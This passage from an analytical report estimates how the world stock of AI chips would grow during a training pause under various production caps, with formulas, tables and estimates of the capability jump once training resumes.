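| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use. Google had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show.

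If OpenAI's share of the chips in operation stayed the same, it had close to 3 million H100e by mid-2026. If half of that went to research and training, as in 2025, it could have put about 1.5 million H100e, or about 5% of all the chips sold, into a single run without taking any from its customers.

In practice, most of even that half went to other things. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, and only a minority went to final training runs and serving users. A training run uses a lot of computing power compared with an experiment, but only a small share of the company's total.

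The largest single site gives a second measure, since a training run is easiest to organise when its chips share one building complex. By Epoch AI's count, the largest site's capacity has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with 2.5-fold for chip output. The record rose from 80,000 H100e at a Google site in Nebraska in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025 and 760,000 in May 2026, and Colossus 2 has since raised it to 1.5 million. Known plans suggest that growth will slow. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, whereas the trend would put the record near 6 million. Developers could still announce a larger site, but they have little time left to build one by then, because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

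A rough calculation shows what one such site could do. If the chips at Colossus 2 reached 30% of their peak 8-bit speed for 90 days:

1.5 million × 1,979 trillion × 0.3 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 7 × 10²⁷ operations

The largest training run for which Epoch AI had an estimate, that of Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though the real record may be higher because developers have published little about their training runs since early 2025. Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in a week and complete one 14 times as large in three months. Developers could already train on a much larger scale if they diverted enough computing power from experiments and customers. After a pause they would have more chips and would have to divert less, because a developer with several times as many chips could use all of a site like Colossus 2 for one training run and keep its other work going.

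Developers can also increase their share. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI calculates that two developers with a fifth of the world's chips would double their share in two and a half years if they kept growing a third faster than everyone else. The computing power available to a leading developer would then grow twice as much as the world's stock.

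Some of these shifts can happen quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, its direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. The large cloud companies have the most computing power to lease. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. When a pause ended, any of them could offer a developer far more chips than it had been using, if the developer outbid existing customers.

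### Why serving capacity grew faster than H100e

Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold because running a model depends on memory as well as arithmetic. The model processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory again, along with a stored record of the conversation called the cache.

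Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At four bits each, the weights occupy 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds however many users are waiting. For B users at once, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000:

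- arithmetic takes about 1.5 × B milliseconds
- fetching from memory takes about 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The rack can read memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the overall speed. Below about 870 users, memory is slower, so faster arithmetic would not help. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed.

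Agents make the problem worse because their conversations are long. According to SemiAnalysis, the caches of long conversations fill the chips' fast memory, so operators must move some data to slower storage and fetch it back in time. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and inter-chip communication as well as operations per second. The index uses Nvidia's GB300 as its unit, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

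A GB300 counts for as many H100e as a GB200, but a rack of GB300s has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, compared with 13.4 for a rack of GB200s, and can do 50% more 4-bit operations per second. Nvidia's customers were switching from the GB200 to the GB300 when the two growth rates diverged.

Tests on agents show a much larger gap between generations. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI systems, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can support per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Forkast reported 91,507 agents per megawatt for a GB300 rack, roughly 20 times the result for the H200, although the GB300 is only about a quarter better than the H200 on 8-bit operations per watt. The size of the gap depends on the test. Nexithon Technologies reports that a rack of Nvidia's new Rubin chips produced 48,929 tokens a second for 1,536 simultaneous requests and 804 for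 five. The 4.6-fold figure would also change under different assumptions about what users ask for and how fast they expect an answer.

For a training stockpile, H100e is still the better unit when arithmetic limits training speed, as it does when a model learns from existing text. For reinforcement learning, it understates the gain. Suppose a developer's chips spent half their time generating attempts and half on arithmetic-heavy training. If generation sped up 4.6-fold and training 2.6-fold, the same job would take 0.5 ÷ 4.6 + 0.5 ÷ 2.6, or 30% of the original time. The job would run 3.3 times as fast after a year in which the stock in H100e grew 2.6-fold.

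If new chips improve faster at serving users than at training, serving the same number of customers also takes a smaller share of the stock each year. Unless demand grew to match, a developer could use a larger share of its chips for training after the pause than before it.

### Would companies keep buying chips?

A pause would remove one reason to buy chips, but not the largest. If all five leading developers split their computing power as OpenAI did, research and training used about 3 million H100e at the end of 2025, between a fifth and a quarter of all the computing power then running. Stopping all research and training, which goes further than a training pause, would free about as much computing power as the chip designers delivered every six or seven weeks in early 2026, and other users could probably absorb it.

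It is harder to say whether they could also absorb two more years of growing deliveries. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. The levels are much less certain than the growth rates. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of world supply, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending on the length of the prompts. Epoch AI put demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, partly by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use it as heavily as those at Apple and Meta. Combining the lowest supply with the highest demand implies that there was already a severe shortage, while the opposite combination puts the shortage more than four years away.

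Prices suggested that it had come early. By May the cost of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, which Epoch AI attributed mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI's overview, updated on 18 November, still said that demand "continues to outstrip supply". The brokers' accounts that Faisal relayed, of resold chip time and falling long-term rents, suggest weaker demand, but they are compatible with a general shortage if a few startups misjudged their own needs. A fall in published contract prices, or a cloud company admitting to idle chips, would be a much better reason to lower a forecast of chip orders.

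All of this evidence comes from a period in which models kept improving. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as customers adopted its models for programming and other long tasks. Some of that growth would have happened without new models, as more companies learned to use the existing ones, and some came from the new models' added abilities. Only the first kind of growth would continue during a pause, and nobody has measured how much of the total it accounts for.

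Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Their estimate starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits chip production. The agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do now. For chip orders to stay on trend through a two-year pause, businesses would have to find that much paying work for agents that were not improving.

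Investors might lose confidence before that point. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and already consumes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies, so they have little room to keep buying ahead of demand. Orders would probably hold up for the first year, because companies have already started building the sites that will open then and have signed contracts to fill them. In the second year, orders could easily fall below trend. The size of the drop would depend partly on whether the pause had a fixed end date. A developer that knows when it can train again has a reason to secure chips before its rivals do, even if it has too few customers to use them all in the meantime.

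## How the stockpile grows with and without a production cap

If chip output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock of compute will be almost 16 times as large at the end of a three-year training pause as at the start. A cap that froze output on the first day would reduce that to a little under four times. These figures and the projections that follow are this report's own calculations, based on Epoch AI's estimates of past deliveries. Epoch AI has published neither the figures nor the projections.

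### The two formulas

Suppose the stock is S when the pause begins, designers are delivering new computing power at a rate of F per year, and the pause lasts t years. Frozen output adds F every year, so:

stock multiple = 1 + (F ÷ S) × t

If output instead grows by a factor of g each year, designers are delivering at a rate of F × gᵘ once u years have passed. Adding up those deliveries over the whole pause (an integral) gives F × (gᵗ − 1) ÷ ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm, so:

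stock multiple = 1 + (F ÷ S) × (gᵗ − 1) ÷ ln g

Both formulas leave out retired chips for now, and both require a value for F ÷ S. If output has grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time, the stock has too, which means that at any given moment it is growing at a rate of ln 2.5, or about 0.92 times its own size per year. The stock grows only through deliveries, so deliveries must be running at about 0.92 × S per year. In this special case, F ÷ S equals ln g, and the second formula simplifies to a stock multiple of gᵗ.

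Real output has not grown that smoothly, but the ratio is still close to what smooth growth would give. Designers delivered close to 12 million H100e in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of 24 million, against a stock of 32 million. That gives a ratio of 0.75, which understates the ratio at the end of June because output was rising over those six months. On trend, the annual rate at the end of June would have been about a quarter higher, or 30 million, for a ratio of 0.93.

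The last quarter of 2025 gives a slightly higher ratio. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in that quarter at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total for the five large designers, so all five shipped about 4.5 million. Assuming that Nvidia and Google kept delivering at their October rate gives only 4 million, so deliveries evidently kept rising. Four such quarters would make 18 million, which is 0.89 times the 20.2 million H100e that Epoch AI counts as sold through 2025. Correcting for growth within the quarter raises the ratio to about 1.0. A ratio above 0.92 makes sense for that date, because the stock had just tripled in a year.

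### Why last year's deliveries give a lower ratio

Dividing the past year's deliveries by the stock gives a much lower ratio of 0.6, since about 19 million of the 32 million H100e in the mid-2026 stock had arrived in the previous twelve months. Steady growth predicts this, because a stock that grows 2.5-fold in a year was 40% of its present size a year ago, so 60% has arrived since. Deliveries speed up over the year, and by the last day designers are delivering about one and a half times as fast as their average for the year. Using that faster rate raises the ratio to 0.92.

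A freeze at the rate on the day the pause began would let designers keep delivering 29 million H100e a year, while a freeze at the previous twelve months' total would require them to cut deliveries by a third immediately.

Here are the stock multiples when F ÷ S is 0.92. The figures in brackets are the resulting stock in millions of H100e, from a starting stock of 32 million.

| Output during the pause | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
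|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 (80) | 6.3 (200) | 15.6 (500) |
| Frozen | 1.9 (61) | 2.8 (91) | 3.7 (120) |
| Cut to half | 1.5 (47) | 1.9 (61) | 2.4 (76) |
| Stopped | 1 (32) | 1 (32) | 1 (32) |

And here they are with F ÷ S at 0.6:

| Output during the pause | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.0 (63) | 4.4 (142) | 10.6 (338) |
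| Frozen | 1.6 (51) | 2.2 (70) | 2.8 (90) |
| Cut to half | 1.3 (42) | 1.6 (51) | 1.9 (61) |
| Stopped | 1 (32) | 1 (32) | 1 (32) |

The lower figures in the top row of the second table describe a case where buyers cut their orders by a third when the pause begins, and output then grows from that lower level at the old pace. That could well happen. If output instead continues on trend, next year's deliveries are 2.5 times last year's, or 1.5 × S, and the stock reaches 2.5 × S, as in the first table. Anyone who projects an unbroken trend but takes last year's deliveries for today's rate will underestimate the three-year stock by a third.

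A pause that began at the end of 2026 would start from about 50 million H100e if output stayed on trend for the rest of the year. Every total in brackets would then be about 1.6 times as large, and the multiples would stay the same.

For an unconstrained pause, the one-year figure is a reasonable forecast, but the three-year figure of 500 million H100e is closer to a ceiling. The present trend is somewhat ahead of older expectations. It would take the stock to about 126 million by the end of 2027, whereas AI 2027 forecast in 2025 that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million by then. Power is a bigger obstacle. Even if leading chips keep becoming about 40% more energy-efficient each year, as Epoch AI finds they have been, the chips delivered over three years of trend growth would need roughly 200 to 270 gigawatts. All the world's AI data centres had tens of gigawatts at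 the end of 2025. Annual spending on chips and data centres would also have to nearly double each year, from almost $1 trillion today to about $7 trillion, and investors seem unlikely to pay that for models that had not improved in three years.

### How much of the increase a freeze removes

There are two sensible ways to measure a cap's effect, and they produce quite different results. The simpler way is to count the H100e that the cap stops designers from delivering. The other is to measure the difference in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This suits questions about capability better because, in models of AI progress, each doubling of computing power usually counts about the same, whether the stock goes from 1 to 2 or from 8 to 16.

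| Share of the increase that a freeze removes | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In H100e | 39% | 65% | 81% |
| In orders of magnitude | 29% | 43% | 52% |

Over three years, trend growth multiplies the stock by 15.6, or 1.19 orders of magnitude. Freezing the rate of production cuts that to a factor of 3.7, or 0.57 orders of magnitude. Measured in orders of magnitude, the freeze removes about half of the growth over three years and less than a third over one year.

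A freeze does little in a short pause because frozen output and growing output start at the same level and diverge only gradually. If F ÷ S equals ln g, the share of the stockpile's increase that remains under a freeze, measured in orders of magnitude, is ln(1 + x) ÷ x, where x is t × ln g. That share falls slowly, reaching one half only after two years and nine months.

If output is frozen during the pause, a developer would come out of a one-year pause with as many chips as it would have had after eight and a half months of trend growth, and out of a three-year pause with as many as after seventeen months.

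An immediate cut works much faster than a freeze. Halving output on the first day removes 59% of a one-year increase in the stockpile, more than a freeze removes in three years. The level at which output is frozen therefore matters more than it looks. A freeze at the previous twelve months' total (0.6) cuts output by a third from the latest rate (0.92), so it removes 49% of a one-year increase, compared with 29% for a freeze at the latest rate.

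### How long chips last

Chips from before the pause would make up only 6% of the stock after three years of trend growth, but 27% after three years of frozen output. A forecast for a capped pause therefore has to account for chips being retired.

Suppose every chip works for exactly five years. With frozen output, the stock levels off after five years at 5 × F, because it then consists only of the last five years' deliveries. With F at 0.92 × S, that is about 4.6 times today's stock. Three years into the freeze, the multiple is 3.6 instead of 3.7, because few of today's chips will have retired by then. Most of the original stock retires in the fifth year, because 60% of it was delivered in the last year before the pause.

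The stock levels off at 2.7 times today's if chips last three years, and at 5.5 times if they last six. If governments stopped production altogether and chips lasted five years, the stock would shrink by 16% in three years and almost disappear by the end of the fifth year.

Epoch AI considers a lifespan of three to six years likely, but acknowledges that the exact figure is controversial. In a March 2025 analysis of how long leading chips stay competitive, Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained with it. The median was 3.9 years, and individual designs ranged from 2.3 to 4.5. For all notable models, not only the largest, the median was closer to two years.

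These figures should not go straight into the formula. They start when a design is released, though customers may keep buying it for another two or three years. They end with the last model trained on the chip, though its owner can still use it to serve customers after that. Above all, they come from years when much better chips were arriving in ever larger numbers. Epoch AI also found that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to provide less than half of Nvidia's cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction. But that total was growing 2.3-fold a year, so this could happen even if no old chips failed.

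A production cap would slow the arrival of replacements, giving owners more reason to keep old chips running. A chip lifespan of five or six years is therefore a better guess for a capped pause than three. At sites short of electricity, however, every new chip may still replace an old one.

### Caps on chips, on H100e and on growth

A government could limit the number of chips, their total computing power, or how fast either the output or the stock grows. The table compares several of these limits, assuming that each starts on the first day of the pause and that no chips are retired. The last column gives the share of the three-year increase, measured in orders of magnitude, that each limit removes.

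| Limit | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output frozen in H100e | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 52% |
| Output frozen in number of chips | 2.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 29% |
| Output in H100e may grow 25% a year | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 42% |
| Stock in H100e may grow 50% a year | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 56% |

The second row assumes that chips keep improving 1.6-fold a year, the long-run rate. At that rate, a freeze on the number of chips lets the stock grow almost twice as large in three years as a freeze on computing power does. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found the same split in the largest machines, whose performance grew about 2.5-fold a year because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold. AI 2027 assumed a slower improvement of 1.35-fold a year, which would make the three-year multiple 5.5.

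Chips do not improve at a steady rate, though, so a cap on the number produced could work well one year and fail the next. According to Epoch AI's quarterly table, Nvidia and Google together delivered 660,000 chips in the third quarter of 2023 and 1.62 million in the same quarter of 2024, while the average chip became only 5% more powerful. A year later they delivered 1.81 million, just 12% more, but the average chip was 2.8 times as powerful. Freezing the number of chips in autumn 2023 would have prevented nearly all of the next year's growth in output of computing power. A freeze in autumn 2024 would only have reduced the next year's growth from 3.1-fold to 2.8-fold.

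Nvidia's Rubin chips are only now arriving, so the next few years may begin like autumn 2024, when a new generation of chips was also just arriving. Google's TPUs already show, on a small scale, how computing power can grow even if the number of chips is capped. Epoch AI estimates that in one quarter, TPU shipments rose 65% in units and doubled in computing power. If a law had held the number of TPUs shipped constant, the computing power shipped could still have risen by about 21%.

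Manufacturers could also evade a cap on the number of chips without designing anything new. In the first quarter of 2025, 30% of the chips Nvidia sold were H20s, a model weakened for China that has about 15% of an H100's computing power. If a cap had forced Nvidia to ration its chips, it could have built B200s instead of H20s. By Epoch AI's figures, that would have raised the computing power of the quarter's output by half with the same number of chips. Manufacturers would also be tempted to put more silicon into each package, since the law would count a larger package as one chip.

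A cap measured in H100e closes these gaps but leaves one in memory. In the year that Li studied, the new chips had 1.6 times the computing power of the old stock but 3.6 times its capacity to run AI agents. Each H100e delivered that year could therefore run more than twice as many agents as an average H100e from before. A cap that counted only arithmetic would give chipmakers a strong incentive to keep increasing the number of agents each H100e can run. A freeze measured in H100e would therefore hold back reinforcement learning and serving customers less than the table suggests.

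The obvious remedy is a cap that also counts memory. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips was growing 4.1-fold a year and their computing power 3.4-fold, a large enough difference for a law to treat them separately. High-bandwidth memory is also practical to count because three companies make most of it, and a regulator could check their deliveries against the chip designers' reports.

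The effect of a growth limit depends on whether it applies to output or to the stock. If output may grow by 25% a year, the stock never levels off, and the limit achieves less each year than a freeze on output would. A limit of 50% a year on the stock's growth is stricter at first than it sounds. On trend, the stock grows by 150% a year, so designers would have to cut deliveries by 56% on the first day. They could then increase deliveries by 50% a year, returning to the original rate after two years. Under this limit, the stock could grow by the same percentage each year of the pause, whereas a freeze on output lets it grow by 92% in the first year and 32% in the third.

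All of these limits assume that every large producer obeys. Huawei supplied about 3% of the five designers' output in the last quarter of 2025. If everyone else froze output and Huawei's kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the three-year multiple would be 4.1 instead of 3.7. Exempting Google instead, which supplied 22%, would raise it to 6.3. These figures may be too low, because an exempt producer would gain customers that the others turned away and, if it found enough memory, could grow faster than before.

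### Chips already on their way, and caps that start late

The amount of computing power in use would grow even if governments stopped all chip production on the first day, because some delivered chips would not yet be installed. If installation takes three months, as Epoch AI assumes, about a fifth of the delivered stock is awaiting installation at any time during trend growth. Installing this backlog would raise the number of H100e in operation by about a quarter, or by almost 60% if installation takes six months. The backlog would also add to growth under a freeze. With a three-month delay, the running stock would be 4.4 times its starting size after three years, compared with 3.7 times for the delivered stock.

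Customers have also ordered chips that have not yet been delivered. According to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, chief executive Hock Tan said in June 2026 that Broadcom was contractually committed to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of chips for OpenAI in 2027. Meta had already ordered one gigawatt for delivery from the second half of 2027. At the efficiency of Google's TPUv7, a gigawatt powers about 1.2 million H100e, so the two orders total about 2.8 million H100e.

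If a cap exempted only firm orders like these, the effect would be small. Exempting every announced agreement would let through many more chips. Tan also mentioned five gigawatts for Anthropic, starting in 2027, and a total of three for Meta by the end of 2028. With OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts, the total is 9.3 gigawatts, or about 11 million H100e. That is a third of the mid-2026 stock, from a company that supplies about a quarter of the world's output. If a freeze exempted these chips, the three-year multiple would rise from 3.7 to 4.1. Such an exemption would also encourage every other buyer to sign an agreement before the law passed.

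If the cap starts a year late, the stock and the rate of output both grow 2.5-fold in the meantime. Freezing output at its new level would then leave the stock at 7.1 times its starting size at the end of the three-year pause, almost twice the 3.7 times that a prompt freeze would have allowed. If the law instead required designers to return to the original rate when the cap took effect, the stock would reach only 4.3 times its starting size. Most of the harm from a late start comes from the higher base, which a government can avoid by basing the cap on the rate of output at a date that has already passed.

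Governments have set baselines at past dates for many things, but chipmakers would certainly object to one here, since they would have spent the year building capacity they could not use. Setting the base date even one quarter later could let one supplier deliver a good deal more every year for the rest of the pause. Broadcom, for example, expected its AI semiconductor revenue to grow 30% in a single quarter, according to Fierce Network.

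Another drawback of a late cap with a base date in the future is that chipmakers would gain a larger allowance by shipping as much as possible before that date. Memory shortages would limit how far they could speed up, but they could also sell chips from inventory. Once the cap was in force, they could build up unfinished parts to use when it ended. A cap that counted chips only on delivery would not include memory and silicon awaiting final assembly.

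### Which inputs matter most

The table below changes one input at a time and gives the stock multiple after a three-year pause, except in the second row, which changes the length of the pause. The inputs are ordered by how much they affect the multiple.

| Input | Range | No cap | Frozen output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output without a cap | none to 3.3-fold a year | 3.7–28 | 3.7 |
| Length of the pause | 1 to 3 years | 2.5–15.6 | 1.9–3.7 |
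| Unit and base date of the cap | H100e from the first day, to number of chips or a base set a year late | 15.6 | 3.7–7.1 |
| F ÷ S at the start | 0.6 to 1.0 | 10.6–17.0 | 2.8–4.0 |
| Chip life | 3 to 6 years | 14.6–15.6 | 2.7–3.7 |
| Error in all chip counts | a factor of 1.5 either way | 15.6 | 3.7 |

The growth rate without a cap is the input hardest to estimate from past data. The 2.5-fold trend that Juniewicz and You measured covers a period of steadily improving models. The earlier estimate was 3.3-fold, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. For a pause, lower growth rates matter more. If demand weakened so much that output stopped growing, a freeze would remove nothing. If output grew by half each year, a freeze would remove 29% of the three-year increase, and at 3.3-fold growth it would remove 60%. A production cap would therefore have the largest effect if investors stayed confident,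 which is also when the affected companies would fight it hardest.

The length of the pause has almost as large an effect, but governments would choose it, or at least try to. They would also choose the unit and base date of a freeze, which affect its result more than anything engineers could learn about how long chips last.

F ÷ S ranks fourth, and most of its range comes from whether we use the latest rate or last year's total, rather than from uncertainty in the data. Chip life makes little difference in an unconstrained pause. Under a freeze it could matter as much as F ÷ S, but only if chips wore out in three years. The three-year multiple is nearly the same whether chips last five years or six.

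Errors in the chip counts matter least because they largely cancel. If Epoch AI's counts were all a third too low, S and F would both be 1.5 times as large, and the multiples would stay the same. The totals in H100e would also be 1.5 times as large, so an unconstrained three-year pause would end with 750 million instead of 500 million. An error in only one designer's count changes the ratio between S and F slightly. When Epoch AI corrected its Amazon figures, it removed less than 4% of the world's stock. Even if all of those chips had been delivered in the latest year, the correction would have lowered the three-year multiple under a freeze by only about 0.1.

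## What models of AI progress say about the jump after a pause

Each further step in capability usually takes a multiple of the computing power behind the last one, so a compute stock 16 times as large would not make the next model 16 times as capable. Developers also improve their models in ways that can't be predicted from the number of chips. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. But o3 had a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

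The size of the jump therefore depends on what developers need besides chips, and on whether they could still get it during a pause.

### Catching up, or resuming at the old pace

AI Impacts describes two simple pictures of what happens when a developer pauses larger training runs and then resumes them. In one, progress follows an underlying curve and the developer returns to it, so after a two-year pause its models would soon be as good as if it had never stopped. In the other, progress resumes at the old pace from where it stopped, so the developer stays two years behind. AI Impacts thinks the actual result would fall between the two but does not know where.

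Capability can return to the curve after a pause only if the things that drive it keep accumulating while training is on hold, as chips would and methods might. AI Impacts asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained in 2018 with the same computing power would have been. If the model would have been only a little weaker, developers in 2018 mostly lacked computing power, and a stockpile would let them catch up after a pause. If it would have been far weaker, they also lacked several years of better methods, and catching up would require researchers to keep finding such methods during the pause.

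Progress would resume at the old pace if it came mainly from having built the previous model. Developers learn how to carry out larger training runs by doing large ones. Better models also speed up research, attract talented staff and generate useful data, such as records of how people use a chatbot. A pause would hold back all of these, so AI Impacts considers a full return to the curve unrealistic.

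If a leading developer pauses alone and can then return to the curve, it recovers its lead soon after restarting. If it can't, its lead shrinks by the length of the pause. A production cap also matters only to the extent that developers can return to the curve, because if they resumed at the old pace however many chips they had, there would be no jump for a cap to shrink.

The "old pace" can also change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss (also called log-perplexity) on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A developer that paused in late 2025 and resumed at its old pace would have improved its models much more slowly after the pause than one that paused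 a year later. The world's chip output did not speed up in early 2026, so most of the acceleration must have come from something else, perhaps better methods or OpenAI using more of its chips for research.

### Research speed and the square root of compute

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model whose results fall between the two pictures. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows a developer through a future "takeoff period". It begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability is an index that runs from 0 to 1 between those points, and it rises at this speed:

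speed of progress = research productivity × (share of compute used for research × total compute)^0.5

Because the exponent is 0.5, a developer that quadruples its research compute doubles its speed. Productivity rises tenfold over the period because better models are better at AI research. Total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer uses 50% of that compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

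On these assumptions, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Compute grows eightfold in that time, which by itself makes research about 2.8 times as fast. The tenfold gain in productivity raises that to 28 times by the end. Because research speeds up so much, the developer takes about 15 months to make the first half of the progress and only three to make the second.

Now suppose the developer starts a year late. It has four times as much compute as it would have had, so an eighth of its chips can do the research that half of them would have done a year earlier:

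1/8 × 4 = 1/2 × 1

The same holds at every later stage, because compute keeps growing at the same rate. The developer can reach each milestone on the original path exactly a year late and still have three-eighths of its compute left over.

Gan's growth rate matches OpenAI's in 2024 and 2025 but exceeds that of the world's chip stock. If a developer's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would need a fifth of its chips to repeat the path after a year's wait. If chip output stayed frozen during that year, the developer would need about a quarter of its chips at the restart, and for some time afterwards it would need a larger share than if output had stayed on trend.

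A developer that wanted to catch up would keep using half of its chips for research. In Gan's model, such a developer could pause for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period and finish only 5.2 months late. After the pause, it would need about 11 months for what would otherwise have taken 18, so it would recover a little over half of the lost time.

This probably overstates how well a real developer would catch up. In the model, a developer loses nothing by being out of practice, and its compute keeps growing at the usual rate however long its AI models stay the same. AI Impacts would expect lost practice and unchanged models to slow a developer down. Gan also chose the exponent for illustration rather than estimating it from data.

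### The jump after three years, with and without a cap

Gan's square-root rule can convert the stock multiples for a three-year pause into research speeds. The table does this for a developer that has the same share of the world's chips after the pause as before and divides them between uses in the same way. The last column shows how long the developer would need for research that would have taken 18 months without a pause, with compute growing 2.5-fold a year. After the pause, chip output grows 2.5-fold a year again, starting from the level the cap allowed or, if production had stopped completely, from its level before the pause.

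| Chip output during the pause | Stock multiple | Research speed at restart | Months needed for 18 months of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 15.6 | 3.95 | 5.8 |
| Frozen | 3.7 | 1.94 | 12.3 |
| Cut to half | 2.4 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| Stopped | 1 | 1 | 18 |

With no cap, the developer would work almost four times as fast as before the pause, but would make up only about 12 months of the three years it had lost. With a freeze, it would work nearly twice as fast and make up less than 6 months. Halving output would reduce that to under 3 months.

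The size of the jump depends heavily on the exponent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar rule from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With labour held constant, an exponent of 0.45 makes research 3.4 times as fast after an unconstrained pause and 1.8 times as fast after a freeze, close to Gan's results. The next table covers a wider range of exponents.

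| Exponent | Output on trend | Output frozen | Output halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 | 1.94 | 1.54 |
| 0.7 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 15.6 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

The bottom row is somewhat plausible because Tadepalli counts work by AI as labour, and developers could keep using existing models throughout a training pause. If AI did nearly all the research, 16 times as many chips could run 16 times as many AI researchers and 16 times as many experiments. The two exponents in Greenblatt's rule add up to 1, so research would then be almost 16 times as fast. Human researchers still do a large part of the labour, which is a reason to expect a lower figure. The more of their work AI takes over before or during a pause, the more a stockpile of chips would speed up research afterwards.

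Measured in orders of magnitude, a freeze removes 52% of the speed-up in every row, whatever the exponent, because raising both multiples to the same power scales their orders of magnitude by the same factor. Someone unsure of the exponent can therefore still estimate what fraction of the chip-driven jump a freeze would remove, but not how fast research would be once training resumed.

### If algorithms do most of the work

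All of this assumes that only chips build up during a pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a strong reason to doubt that in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each.

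A run of that size is small for the chips available. In three months, Colossus 2 could complete a run 70 times as large, about 7 × 10²⁷ operations. If Anthropic could push the frontier with far less compute than that, the largest possible run size was not limiting those models, and a stockpile that allowed even larger runs might add less than its size suggests. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so it does not leave out a large part of the compute. But Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models. The most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more.

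Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, a developer needs about a sixth as much computing power to reach the same capability as it did a year earlier. Researchers often combine this with growth in chips by multiplying the two:

effective compute = computing power × algorithmic efficiency

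Over three years, efficiency that improves sixfold a year rises 216-fold, while trend growth multiplies the chip stock by 15.6. Together they would raise effective compute about 3,400-fold, or 3.5 orders of magnitude, of which chips would account for 1.2. A freeze on chip output would remove 0.6 orders of magnitude, which is 52% of the chips' contribution but only 18% of the total increase.

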